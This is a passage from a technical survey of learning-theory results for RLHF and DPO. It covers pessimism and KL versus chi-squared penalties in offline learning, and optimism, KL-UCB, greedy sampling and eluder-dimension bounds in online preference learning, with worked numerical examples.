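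This exponential in B arises because a one-sided comparison gives little information. The exponential in the greedy bound, which becomes exp(R/β) if rewards range from 0 to R, comes from how far a policy can move from the reference. A larger β, or a pessimistic learner with good coverage, can avoid the greedy factor but not the factor in B. With R = B = 5 and β = 1, both factors are about 150, and a greedy learner's bound contains their product.

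In its game for general preferences, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* models the choice probabilities directly, which avoids converting them into rewards. The probability of winning against the equilibrium policy replaces the reward in the formula for the optimum. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the factor exp(1/β) remains but there is no factor in B. The paper's offline guarantee for this setting is of order 1/ε, whereas the earlier result it cites is of order 1/ε².

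## Learning from a fixed dataset: guarantees on reward alone

The reward gap closes more slowly than the regularised gap, because choosing the worse of two responses loses the full difference between their rewards. Unless the best response has a clearly higher reward than the others, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to reduce the reward gap to ε. The constant depends on coverage, and a learner that doesn't account for coverage may not converge.

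### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward with d features and fit its weights to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. They prove that the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences shrinks like d/n. This error is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so a mistake about a rarely compared pair barely affects it.

The counterexample has one prompt with four responses. The reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. (A third weight makes the weights sum to zero but doesn't affect any reward.) The dataset has n − 1 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, and one between responses 2 and 3.

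| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Deduction | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5 | −3.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 5 | −3.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them reveal its weight. The only evidence about the first weight is the single comparison, which response 2 should lose but wins 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, and the estimate stops at about 1.36 only because Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights. The learner then gives response 1, whose reward is 1.0 lower than that of response 4.

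The expected reward gap therefore stays near 0.27 however large n is. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for n above 500. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but the error affects only one comparison in n. At n = 10,000 it adds 0.0006 to the mean squared error, so the reward model looks accurate on its own data.

### Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator

The pessimistic version considers every weight vector that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value over that set is highest. For a policy with average features φ, the worst case is

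θ̂ · (φ − v) − f · √( (φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v) ),

where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector, f is of order √(d/n), and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the dataset. The vector v is a fixed baseline. It is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. KL-PCB deducts uncertainty from each response separately, whereas this method averages the features first, which can only make the deduction smaller.

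The last two columns of the table use v = 0, n = 10,000 and, for illustration, f = 5/√n. Uncertainty about the first weight is of order √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so the deduction for responses 1 and 2 stays near 5 at any sample size. The deduction for response 4 is 5/√n. If the second weight is estimated correctly, the learner picks response 4 once n exceeds 2,500. At smaller n, it picks response 3 and loses only 0.1.

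In general, the reward gap is at most of order Λ · √(d/n), where Λ is the square root in the formula, evaluated for the reward maximiser. To bring the gap down to ε, the learner needs about Λ²d/ε² labels, times the usual exponential factor for comparisons. The same bound holds against any other comparison policy, with Λ evaluated for that policy. The rate is also the same if people rank several responses and the learner splits each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did.

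A lower bound of the same order shows that the slow rate is unavoidable. In the hard problem used to prove it, each of d/3 prompts has two candidates for the best response, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve one of them. The learner can't tell which candidate is better if their rewards differ by less than about Λ · √(d/n), and a wrong guess reduces the reward by the whole difference.

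These results depend on linear rewards. For nonlinear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with a curvature term that does not vanish as n grows. They also acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly with a neural network. They suggest InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original policy as one alternative, and say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for it.

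### Why the KL penalty is not enough

Huang and colleagues disagree. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism, and they prove it with a problem in which the data leave two reward functions equally plausible:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward under r₁ (true) | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
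| Filler | 1/2 − 1/n | 0 | 0 |

A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n responses, so the chance that it includes neither rare response is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is at least 6% and approaches 13.5% for large n. In that case r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose r₂. No learner can then be expected to find Rare 1. But the safe response makes up half the data, so a good method should earn nearly as much reward as a policy that always gives the safe response.

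Under r₂, the KL-regularised policy has weight ½ · exp(1/(2β)) on the safe response and exp(1/β)/(2n) on Rare 2. These weights are equal at β = 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 for n = 10,000. Below that value, the policy gives Rare 2 more often than the safe response. At β = 0.05 it gives Rare 2 69% of the time, and its average reward is 0.34 lower than the safe response's. It also gives every response in the dataset, whether safe or filler, less often than the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have observed DPO lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in practice.

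A larger β fixes the problem on this prompt. At β = 0.11, the learner gives the safe response 98% of the time even though its reward estimate is r₂. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally likely prompt on which a large β lowers performance. There the safe response has a reward of log 2/(2 log n), or 0.038 for n = 10,000, and the other responses have reward 0. The two reward functions agree on this prompt, so there is no estimation error. But if β is at least 1/(2 log n), the reward is too small to outweigh the penalty, and the learner gives the safe response at most two-thirds of the time.

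Averaged over both prompts, the loss relative to always giving the safe response is at least

1/16 if β ≤ 1/(2 log n), and log 2/(16 log n) if β is larger.

Only the first bound is a constant. The second shrinks as n grows, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that a learner with a larger β fails to converge. But the second bound shrinks very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million halves it, while 1/√n falls by a factor of 100.

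The problem changes with n, so this is a worst case for each sample size, not a single problem on which more data never helps. The example also requires an unlucky dataset and a tie broken the wrong way. But it shows that the method is at fault, since a pessimistic learner with the same dataset would give the safe response. Zhu and colleagues' suggestion is therefore partly right. A strong enough KL penalty protects the learner from errors, but it also limits its improvement where its estimates are correct.

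### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. To see why this helps, let u be the error in the estimated reward and s² its mean square over reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under another policy π satisfies

E_π|u| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |u| ] ≤ s · √C_π, where C_π = E_π[ π/π_ref ].

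C_π is the policy's average probability ratio. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so penalising that divergence also penalises C_π, which limits the error. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio, which grows far more slowly.

In the construction above with n = 10,000, a mixed policy gives the safe response and Rare 2 equally often, while a safe policy always gives the safe response. The mixed policy's expected reward is 0.25 higher under the wrong reward function. Its KL divergence is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for the safe policy, so the KL penalty outweighs that advantage only if β is above 0.064. Its average ratio is 5,000, compared with 2 for the safe policy, so a chi-squared penalty outweighs the advantage at any β above 0.0001.

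Now let the learned policy π̂ maximise estimated reward minus (β/2) · C_π. Errors can inflate its estimated reward by at most s · √C_π̂, but it pays (β/2) · C_π̂ for the ratio that makes this possible. The difference is at most s²/(2β), whatever C_π̂ is. For any comparison policy π_c, the three sources of loss add up to

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ s · √C_c + (β/2) · C_c + s²/(2β),

where C_c is the average ratio of π_c. The first term is the error in estimating π_c's reward. The second is bias, because the penalty counts against π_c, and the third is what the learner can lose by exploiting errors. The learned policy's own coverage has dropped out.

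Setting β = s/√C_c makes the total 2s · √C_c. Since s² is of order log N/n for N candidate reward functions, the learner needs about C_c · log N/ε² labels to bring this total down to ε. If the labels are comparisons, that number is multiplied by a factor exponential in the reward range. If s is 0.02 in the three-response example, the bound is 0.13 against a policy that always gives B, whose C_c is 10.1. The bound against a policy that always gives C is 1.26, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

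The learner does not know C_c in advance. Setting β = s gives a guarantee against all comparison policies at once, but the number of labels needed then grows with C_c². In either case, β falls towards zero as the dataset grows, because the penalty is used here only to increase reward.

### From the penalty to an algorithm

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), with

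β · ( z + log z ), with z = π/π_ref,

and clips differences in this implicit reward to a fixed range. The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero, and a zero probability no longer reveals the response's reward. The logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one, and any positive weight on it up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

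With both penalties the probability ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a ratio of 1. A response with an estimated reward 1 higher has a ratio of 22,000 under the KL penalty and 8.8 under the combined one. The two-prompt construction at n = 10,000 shows the consequences for a learner that has settled on r₂:

| β | Loss with KL penalty | Loss with combined penalty |
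|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.178 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.103 |

The KL penalty does slightly better than the combined penalty at β = 0.1 and above. But it cannot go much lower than 0.013 at any β, while the combined penalty reaches a tenth of that.

The theorem for χPO has the same three terms as the bound above. It also assumes that the implicit rewards of all candidate policies vary by at most some V_max, which limits every candidate's ratio to about V_max/β. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy χPO aims for always satisfies such a limit, so the learner can discard candidates that do not, and the assumption does not amount to requiring global coverage. The same step would fail for DPO, whose target can have a ratio exponential in 1/β. Using the limit alone, without the cancellation between error and penalty,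 would give a loss of order n^(−1/3) at best.

A second version, χ²-RLHF, fits an explicit reward model and then optimises the policy. It avoids V_max by adding a small multiple of π to the denominator of the ratio, which caps the penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat those in the original training data:

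| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO differ by no more than the noise. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses and χPO does not, as the theory predicts. The comparison favours χPO somewhat, because Huang and colleagues searched over two extra parameters for χPO that DPO lacks. Judging by the values they list, five of the six χPO runs used a penalty weaker than chi-squared, so the table supports the general idea more than the exact theorem.

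The guarantee does not extend to preferences without an underlying reward. Huang and colleagues describe two preference models and a reference policy under which some equilibrium policy has a ratio of at most 2. But every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 1/8 on one of the two models, however large the dataset. To know that a policy is an equilibrium, the learner must know how that policy performs against every opponent, including those the data do not cover.

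### RLHF and DPO without pessimism

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define both losses and bound the reward gap by way of the regularised one. They assume a linear reward with d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalisation. With coverage factors left out, their bounds on the reward gap are

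RLHF: β · KL(π_max ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n),

DPO: β · KL(π_max ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn).

The second term in each line bounds the regularised gap. The first bounds the difference between the two gaps, and for a fixed β, more data does not reduce it. Suppose d_P = 100, n is one million, and the reward maximiser always gives a response with reference probability 0.001. At β = 0.1 the DPO bound is 0.69 + 0.001, so nearly all of it comes from the penalty. The bound is smallest at β = 0.0038, where it totals 0.05. In general, minimising the DPO bound requires β to shrink like 1/√n, which turns the fast rate for the regularised gap into the slow rate for reward.

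In RLHF, setting β = 0 removes the first term, as Nika and colleagues observe. The learner then maximises the fitted reward with no protection against errors in it, and this method fails in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample. The bound accounts for the failure through its coverage factor, which measures how poorly the data determine the worst-covered feature direction. In the counterexample this factor is at least about √n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

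Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO eventually outperforms RLHF at a fixed β if the two dimensions are equal. This relies on the slow rate for RLHF, which they present as tight. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* later proved a 1/n rate for the same procedure at fixed β, so DPO's apparent advantage is probably an artefact of the earlier analysis.

In Nika and colleagues' analysis of misspecified rewards, the RLHF bound rises by 2e if the best linear reward is wrong by up to e. The DPO bound rises by at most a multiple of β · KL(π_lin ‖ π*_β), where π_lin is the best policy in the class. This product equals the regularised gap of π_lin. It need not vanish as β falls, because π*_β becomes nearly deterministic and the divergence can grow like 1/β. Nika and colleagues argue that it vanishes for small β, but they assume that the divergence stays bounded.

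### Pessimism from an adversarial reward function

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) builds pessimism into the objective without computing any uncertainty term. For each policy, an adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons well but makes the policy look poor relative to a baseline policy. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this adversary:

max over π, min over r, of α · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r),

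where L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and α sets the adversary's strength. According to Huang and colleagues, this method achieves a guarantee under single-policy coverage, which in their usage means a bound on expected reward relative to a comparison policy. The KL penalty is part of the objective but not of that loss.

The problem is hard to solve in this order when the policy is a language model. The practical version swaps the maximum and the minimum, which reduces the objective to the DPO loss plus a term that rewards the policy for giving reference responses, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

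The swapped version fails on Huang and colleagues' two-prompt problem for every α. The reward class contains only r₁ and r₂, and both give the same value on the unlucky dataset, so the learner may again settle on r₂. In the original order, the policy has to do well under both functions, which favours the safe response. Adding the average of r₁ and r₂ to the class would repair the swapped version for any positive α, because the average fits the data equally well and gives no policy an inflated reward to exploit. Neural networks do not generally form a convex class, so the guarantee does not cover the method as developers would use it.

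### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. Best-of-N sampling produces any given response at most N times as often as π_ref does, so its average ratio is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the reward model's errors can inflate the estimated reward of best-of-N sampling by at most s · √N.

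*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a loss of this order can occur. In its lower-bound construction, one response appears among the N draws at least 95% of the time, and the resulting loss in true reward is at least 0.17 · s · √N. When the root mean squared error s is 0.05, this lower bound is 0.08 for N = 100 and 0.27 for N = 1,000. Drawing fewer responses limits the loss but makes rare good responses harder to find. In the three-response example, 100 draws include C less than 10% of the time.

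## Learning online: optimism, greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

An online learner collects labels for responses from its own policies, so it tends to correct rewards it has overestimated. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, suppose the learner estimates the rewards of A and B correctly but overestimates C's by 0.5. Its policy samples C 46% of the time, so a few dozen rounds are enough to reveal the error. A learner that underestimates C's reward by 0.5 samples C only 0.6% of the time and gathers evidence about it eighty times more slowly. Underestimates are therefore the greater danger online, whereas overestimates are the greater danger offline. Many online methods raise uncertain reward estimates instead of lowering them, which is known as optimism.

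### Online methods with the slow rate

Xiong and colleagues collect comparisons in batches, each between responses from two different policies. The main policy is the regularised optimum of the current reward estimate. The other, called the enhancer, differs from the main policy as much as possible in the features that the data determine worst. They consider only enhancers whose KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by β, is no larger than the uncertainty about the difference between the two. With high probability, the true regularised optimum π*_β meets this condition. If the existing data have good coverage, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer.

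XPO, which Xie and co-authors published in 2024, builds optimism into the reward fit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe XPO and two similar methods as choosing the reward function r that maximises

−ℓ(r) + α · max_π J_r(π),

where ℓ(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, J_r is the penalised value with r as the reward, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The adversarial method for offline learning has a similar objective, but there the value term has the opposite sign.

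Suppose the comparisons have settled the rewards of A and B at 0 and 0.5 but have never included C. Rewards of 0 and 1 for C then fit equally well. At β = 0.2 the best penalised value is 0.149 if C's reward is 0 and 0.163 if it is 1, so the objective selects 1. The resulting policy gives C about once in 15 responses instead of once in 2,100, and the learner soon finds out whether C is any good. (The objective also needs a convention that fixes the level of the reward. Otherwise, adding a constant to every reward would increase the second term without changing the fit.)

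Zhao and colleagues (2025) list the sample complexity of Xiong and colleagues' method as d²/ε², where d is the number of features, and that of XPO as d · log N/ε², where d is instead a complexity measure of the function class. They leave out other logarithms and the usual exponential factor for comparisons. Both bounds are for the regularised gap, so these methods have the slow rate on a loss for which the fast rate is possible.

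Let b be the uncertainty in a reward estimate r̂, so that the optimistic estimate r̂ + b is between r and r + 2b. The older, linear argument bounds the regularised gap in one round by twice the average of b over the current policy's responses, so total regret is at most about 2 Σ b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ b is at most √(T · Σ b²). With a linear reward, Σ b² grows only logarithmically with T, so this bound is of order √T, which is the slow rate. Bounding regret by Σ b² instead would give a logarithmic rate.

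### Two-stage sampling

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reached the fast rate for the regularised gap by changing policy only once during data collection. For ratings, their two-stage method works as follows:

1. Draw m responses from the reference policy, collect ratings and fit a first estimate r̂₀ by least squares.
2. Compute the policy π₀ proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂₀/β), draw n responses from it and collect ratings.
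3. Fit a final estimate r̂ to all m + n ratings and output the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β).

The first stage has to make the estimate roughly right for every response. With m ratings, the squared error for any single response is at most of order D² · log N/m, so an error of at most β everywhere takes

m ≈ D² · log N/β².

The final estimate r̂ is also within β of the true reward everywhere, because the final fit includes the first batch. The same holds for any reward f that lies between r and r̂, so f and r̂₀ differ by at most 2β. The optimal policy for f satisfies

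π_f/π₀ = exp( (f − r̂₀)/β ) · Z₀/Z_f ≤ e² · e² = e⁴,

where Z₀ and Z_f are the normalising sums of the two policies. The quadratic bound averages the squared error over responses from π_f. That average is now at most e⁴ times the average over responses from π₀, and the second batch consists of such responses. With constants left out, the regularised gap is at most log N/(βn), so n ≈ log N/(βε) is enough. Adding the two batches gives

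( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) · log N.

If all the ratings came from the reference policy, the squared error under π_f could be D² times the average in the data at every stage of learning, and the total would be D² · log N/(βε). Two-stage sampling pays the factor D² only in its first stage. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, the largest D² is 1,000 without shared features, and its average under the regularised optimum, which pessimism uses, is 72. With constants and log N left out, the numbers of labels are:

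| Target regularised gap | Reference data, no pessimism | Reference data, pessimism | Two-stage sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 3,600 | 25,050 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 36,000 | 25,500 |
| 0.001 | 5 million | 360,000 | 30,000 |

For a target of 0.1, two-stage sampling wastes labels because it measures every reward accurately, including those that hardly affect the optimum. After those initial measurements, reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 takes only 4,500 more labels.

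Zhao and colleagues argue that the method suits RLHF because it needs only one intermediate policy, and collecting feedback while the model keeps changing is expensive. However, the first stage needs impractically many samples if some response has a very large D², and the developer has to know D² to choose m. When coverage is instead a ratio of probabilities within a KL ball, Zhao and colleagues prove only a bound in which the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε), and they leave open whether it could be an added term.

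### KL-UCB and the eluder dimension

KL-UCB needs no coverage assumption. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, meaning the highest reward that is still plausible given the data. In each round, the algorithm fits r̂ to all the ratings so far, adds a bonus b and draws a response from the policy proportional to π_ref · exp((r̂ + b)/β). Zhao and colleagues (2025) set b to the smaller of 1 and c · U, where

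U²(x, y) = sup ( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / ( λ + Σ_i ( g(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, y_i) )² ).

The supremum is over pairs of candidate reward functions, the sum is over past rounds, and λ is a small positive constant. U² resembles D², but its denominator contains the learner's own data instead of an average over the reference policy. The multiplier c² is of order log(NT/δ). (The theorem as printed gives this value to c, which would add another logarithm to the regret.)

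When the responses share no features, a response's bonus depends only on how many ratings it has. In a March 2026 version by Ji and colleagues, the bonus after m ratings is √(2 · log(TK/δ)/m), where K is the number of responses, and the algorithm caps r̂ + b at 1. In the three-response example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, all three estimates start at 1, so the learner begins by following the reference policy. After 30 rounds, A has about 27 ratings and its estimate starts to fall towards 0. As the estimates for A and B settle, C's share rises from 0.1% towards 6.6%, its share under the regularised optimum. If C's true reward were 0, its share would rise in the same way until C had enough ratings to bring its estimate down.

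The proof that optimism works mirrors the proof for pessimism. The error in the optimistic estimate, u = r̂ + b − r, is never negative, so the average squared error rises instead of falling as the reward moves from r to r̂ + b. It is largest under the learner's own policy π_t, which gives

J(π*_β) − J(π_t) ≤ (1/β) · E_x E_{π_t}[ u² ] ≤ (4/β) · E_x E_{π_t}[ b² ].

This bound depends only on the learned policy, which is also the policy the online learner collects data from. If π_t has a large regularised gap, it must often generate responses with large bonuses, and rating those responses reduces the bonuses.

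Regret is therefore at most of order (c²/β) · Σ U², and this bound depends on how large the sum can be. The eluder dimension is the largest possible value of Σ min(1, U²) over all sequences of T prompts and responses. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the number of times new data can surprise the learner. With three unrelated responses and λ = 1, U² is at most 1/(1 + m) for a response that already has m ratings, so the sum over 10,000 rounds is at most about 26. With d features and a linear reward, the eluder dimension is of order d · log T. Xiong and colleagues quote a related bound for features of length at most 1. With ten features and λ = 1, U can exceed 0.5 in at most 228 rounds, however long learning continues.

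KL-UCB's regularised regret is then at most of order

(d/β) · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. This corresponds to about d · log N/(βε) labels for a regularised gap of ε. How often the reference policy gives each response has no effect on d. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to problems with H steps. They replace the optimal policy with the learned one a step at a time and apply the bandit argument to each replacement. This adds a factor of H² to the regret, which they suggest later work might reduce.

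### Nearly matching bounds for K responses

For a single prompt with K unrelated responses, the eluder dimension and log N are both of order K · log T, so the general bound on regularised regret becomes K² · log²T/β. Ji and colleagues removed a factor of K. Their upper bounds, with logarithms of K and 1/δ left out, are

K · log²T/β when 1/β ≤ √(T/K), and √(KT · log T) when 1/β is larger.

The first bound comes from counting ratings. A response's squared bonus is proportional to one over its number of ratings, so its successive ratings contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about log T per response and K · log T in total. The numerator of the squared bonus contributes the second factor of log T. The count depends on which responses the policy drew, whereas regret averages over those it could have drawn. A routine bound on the difference would add a term of order √T, which grows faster than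 the logarithmic bound. Ji and colleagues avoid this with a finer argument that uses the fact that most of the terms are small.

They also prove lower bounds of order

(K/β) · log(β²T/K) and √(KT)/log K

in the same two regimes (the second needs at least nine responses). In the strong-penalty regime, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by about one factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that the upper bound has one too many, because it has to hold with high probability in every round at once.

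Ji and colleagues get the factor K by making the learner uncertain about many responses at once. They give half of the responses a reward of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, chosen independently for each, and the rest a reward of 1/2. The usual hard problem, in which the learner has to find one special response, would not give this factor, because a strong penalty keeps every good policy close to the reference. With a uniform reference policy, each response then has a probability of about 1/K, so a mistake about one response adds only 1/K as much to the loss. After t rounds a typical response has t/K ratings, so the learner cannot detect a Δ of about √(K/t). Each mistake adds about Δ²/(βK), or 1/(βt), to the loss, and a constant fraction of the K responses are in doubt, so the loss in round t is of order K/(βt). Summing this from round K/β² to round T gives the logarithm.

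In this argument, Δ changes with t, but a real problem has fixed rewards. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the rewards from a continuous range, so that in every round some pairs of values in the range are still too close for the learner to tell apart.

Solving the condition 1/β = √(T/K) for the number of rounds gives T = K/β². A learner with a weak penalty starts in the square-root regime and enters the logarithmic regime later. Ji and colleagues tested this with K = 4, rewards of Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy and one million rounds. For each of five values of 1/β, they took the largest regret over many values of Δ.

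| 1/β | K/β | Round at which the regimes meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Infinite (no penalty) | – | Never |

Without a penalty, regret grew like √t after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, more so when the penalty was stronger. Both findings agree with the theory. At 1/β = 500, the formulas predict the switch to logarithmic growth in the last round, so that run could show at most the start of it. The simulation does not test the factor K, since K was 4 throughout.

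The same pattern holds for general reward functions. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that KL-UCB's regularised regret is at most the smaller of d/β and √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. They proved bounds of the same form for learning from comparisons, under both the Bradley–Terry model and general preferences.

### Why greedy sampling explores unaided

Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus and always uses the regularised optimum of the current estimate. In an ordinary bandit problem this can fail badly, because a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimate may never return to a good response that did poorly in its first few trials.

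With a KL penalty, the policy is π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the exponential is at least 1 and Z is at most exp(1/β), so every response keeps a probability of at least

exp(−1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

in every round, however wrong the estimate is. In the three-response example, the learner is sure to give C at least once in 7,400 rounds on average at β = 0.5, once in 148,000 at β = 0.2 and once in 22 million at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore never stops exploring, but with a weak penalty it may explore too slowly to be of any use.

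*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves logarithmic regularised regret for this method with comparison feedback. Under Bradley–Terry, the bound is of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · d · log(NT),

where d is the eluder dimension for comparisons. Compared with KL-UCB, the learner saves the work of computing a bonus, and the price in the bound is the factor exp(2/β). This factor is 7.4 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

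### Removing the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension can be large even when the class of reward functions is small. Suppose there are a million responses, and the true reward is either 0 for all of them or 1 for exactly one and 0 for the rest. There are about a million candidate functions, so log N is only 13.8. But every response the learner has not yet tried could be the one with reward 1, so the eluder dimension is about a million.

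Wang and colleagues proved that the regularised regret of greedy sampling does not have to depend on the eluder dimension. For ratings, their bound is of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof has three steps. First, the quadratic bound shows that the gap in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error under some policy π′, which is the optimum for a reward between the true one and the estimate. Second, least squares ensures that the average squared errors under the policies used in the t − 1 earlier rounds sum to at most 72 · log(2NT³/δ). Third, π′ and all the earlier policies are optima for rewards between 0 and 1, so π′ gives any response at most exp(2/β) times as often as any earlier policy did. The squared error under π′ is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average over the earlier rounds, which falls like 1/(t − 1). Summing over T rounds gives a factor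 of log T.

KL-UCB's analysis needs the eluder dimension because a new policy might concentrate on responses that earlier policies rarely produced. The KL penalty limits this concentration, to a degree measured by the factor exp(2/β).

In the example with a million responses, the learner can achieve a small regularised gap without finding the good one. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.2. The regularised optimum gives the good response only 0.015% of the time, so a learner that follows the reference policy has a regularised gap of about 0.00003, although its reward gap is almost 1. The bound can leave out the samples needed to find the good response because, under a strong penalty, finding it hardly reduces the regularised gap.

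Wang and colleagues compare the two methods by their bounds. Greedy sampling has the smaller one when exp(2/β) · log T is below the eluder dimension, up to constants. Over a million rounds, the eluder dimension would have to exceed the following values:

| β | Eluder dimension at which the bounds are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 754 |
| 0.2 | 304,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 billion |

A large neural network might have an eluder dimension above any of these values, in which case neither bound would be informative at β = 0.1.

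They also ran both methods for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of 1/β, but KL-UCB overtook it as 1/β grew towards 2,000. With nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 62, so greedy sampling has the better bound only for 1/β up to about 1. Its lower regret at moderate values suggests that the exponential factor in its bound is pessimistic for ordinary problems. The constants are also pessimistic, since the proof's explicit bound for this experiment at β = 1 and δ = 0.05 is about 156,000, although the total regret could not exceed 5,000.

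For comparisons under Bradley–Terry, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order as for ratings. For general preferences, the loss is the learned policy's shortfall against its best opponent in the regularised game. Their bound without the eluder dimension has the factor exp(3/β)/β, and a second bound, which keeps the eluder dimension, has the factor exp(1/β)/β. They read the 2025 paper's appendix as giving a factor of exp(3/β)/β + exp(9/β)/β³ for this case. At β = 0.5, the second bound reduces that factor from about 525 million to about 15.

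### Comparisons between unequal responses

Wang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a comparison is never very one-sided. A wider range brings back the factor that is exponential in the reward range. In online learning, the size of that factor depends partly on which responses the learner chooses to compare.

Chen and colleagues trace the factor to one-sided comparisons, which give little information about rewards. Suppose the current policy gives a response with reward 8, the best response has reward 10, and the reference policy gives responses with reward 0. Against the reference policy's responses, the current response wins 99.97% of the time and the best one 99.995%. In 10,000 comparisons each, the current response would lose about three times on average and the best one less than once, so the learner can hardly tell them apart. Against a response with reward 8, the current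 response wins half the time and the best one 88%, so a few dozen comparisons are enough to distinguish them.

This is a problem for methods that draw the second response from the reference policy, as the greedy algorithm for comparisons does, because each label becomes less informative as training improves the first response. Drawing both responses from the current policy partly avoids this, but Chen and colleagues report that all earlier bounds for online RLHF under Bradley–Terry grow exponentially with the reward range R.

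Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent over about R stages, keeping it fixed within each one. The learner fits a reward function with an optimistic term like XPO's, except that the term is the policy's predicted win rate against the opponent instead of its penalised value. At the end of each stage, the algorithm picks the next opponent at random from the policies used in that stage.

Two facts make this work. First, if the learned response's reward exceeds the opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The conversion factor therefore grows linearly with R instead of exponentially. Second, a weak opponent still allows steady progress. If the best response's reward exceeds the opponent's by 5, it wins 99.3% of the time. For a learner to come within 10 percentage points of that win rate, its response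 must lead the opponent by at least 2.1. Each stage thus gains at least a constant amount of reward until the opponent is good enough for the first fact to apply.

The resulting sample complexity is of order

d · R⁷ · log N/ε²,

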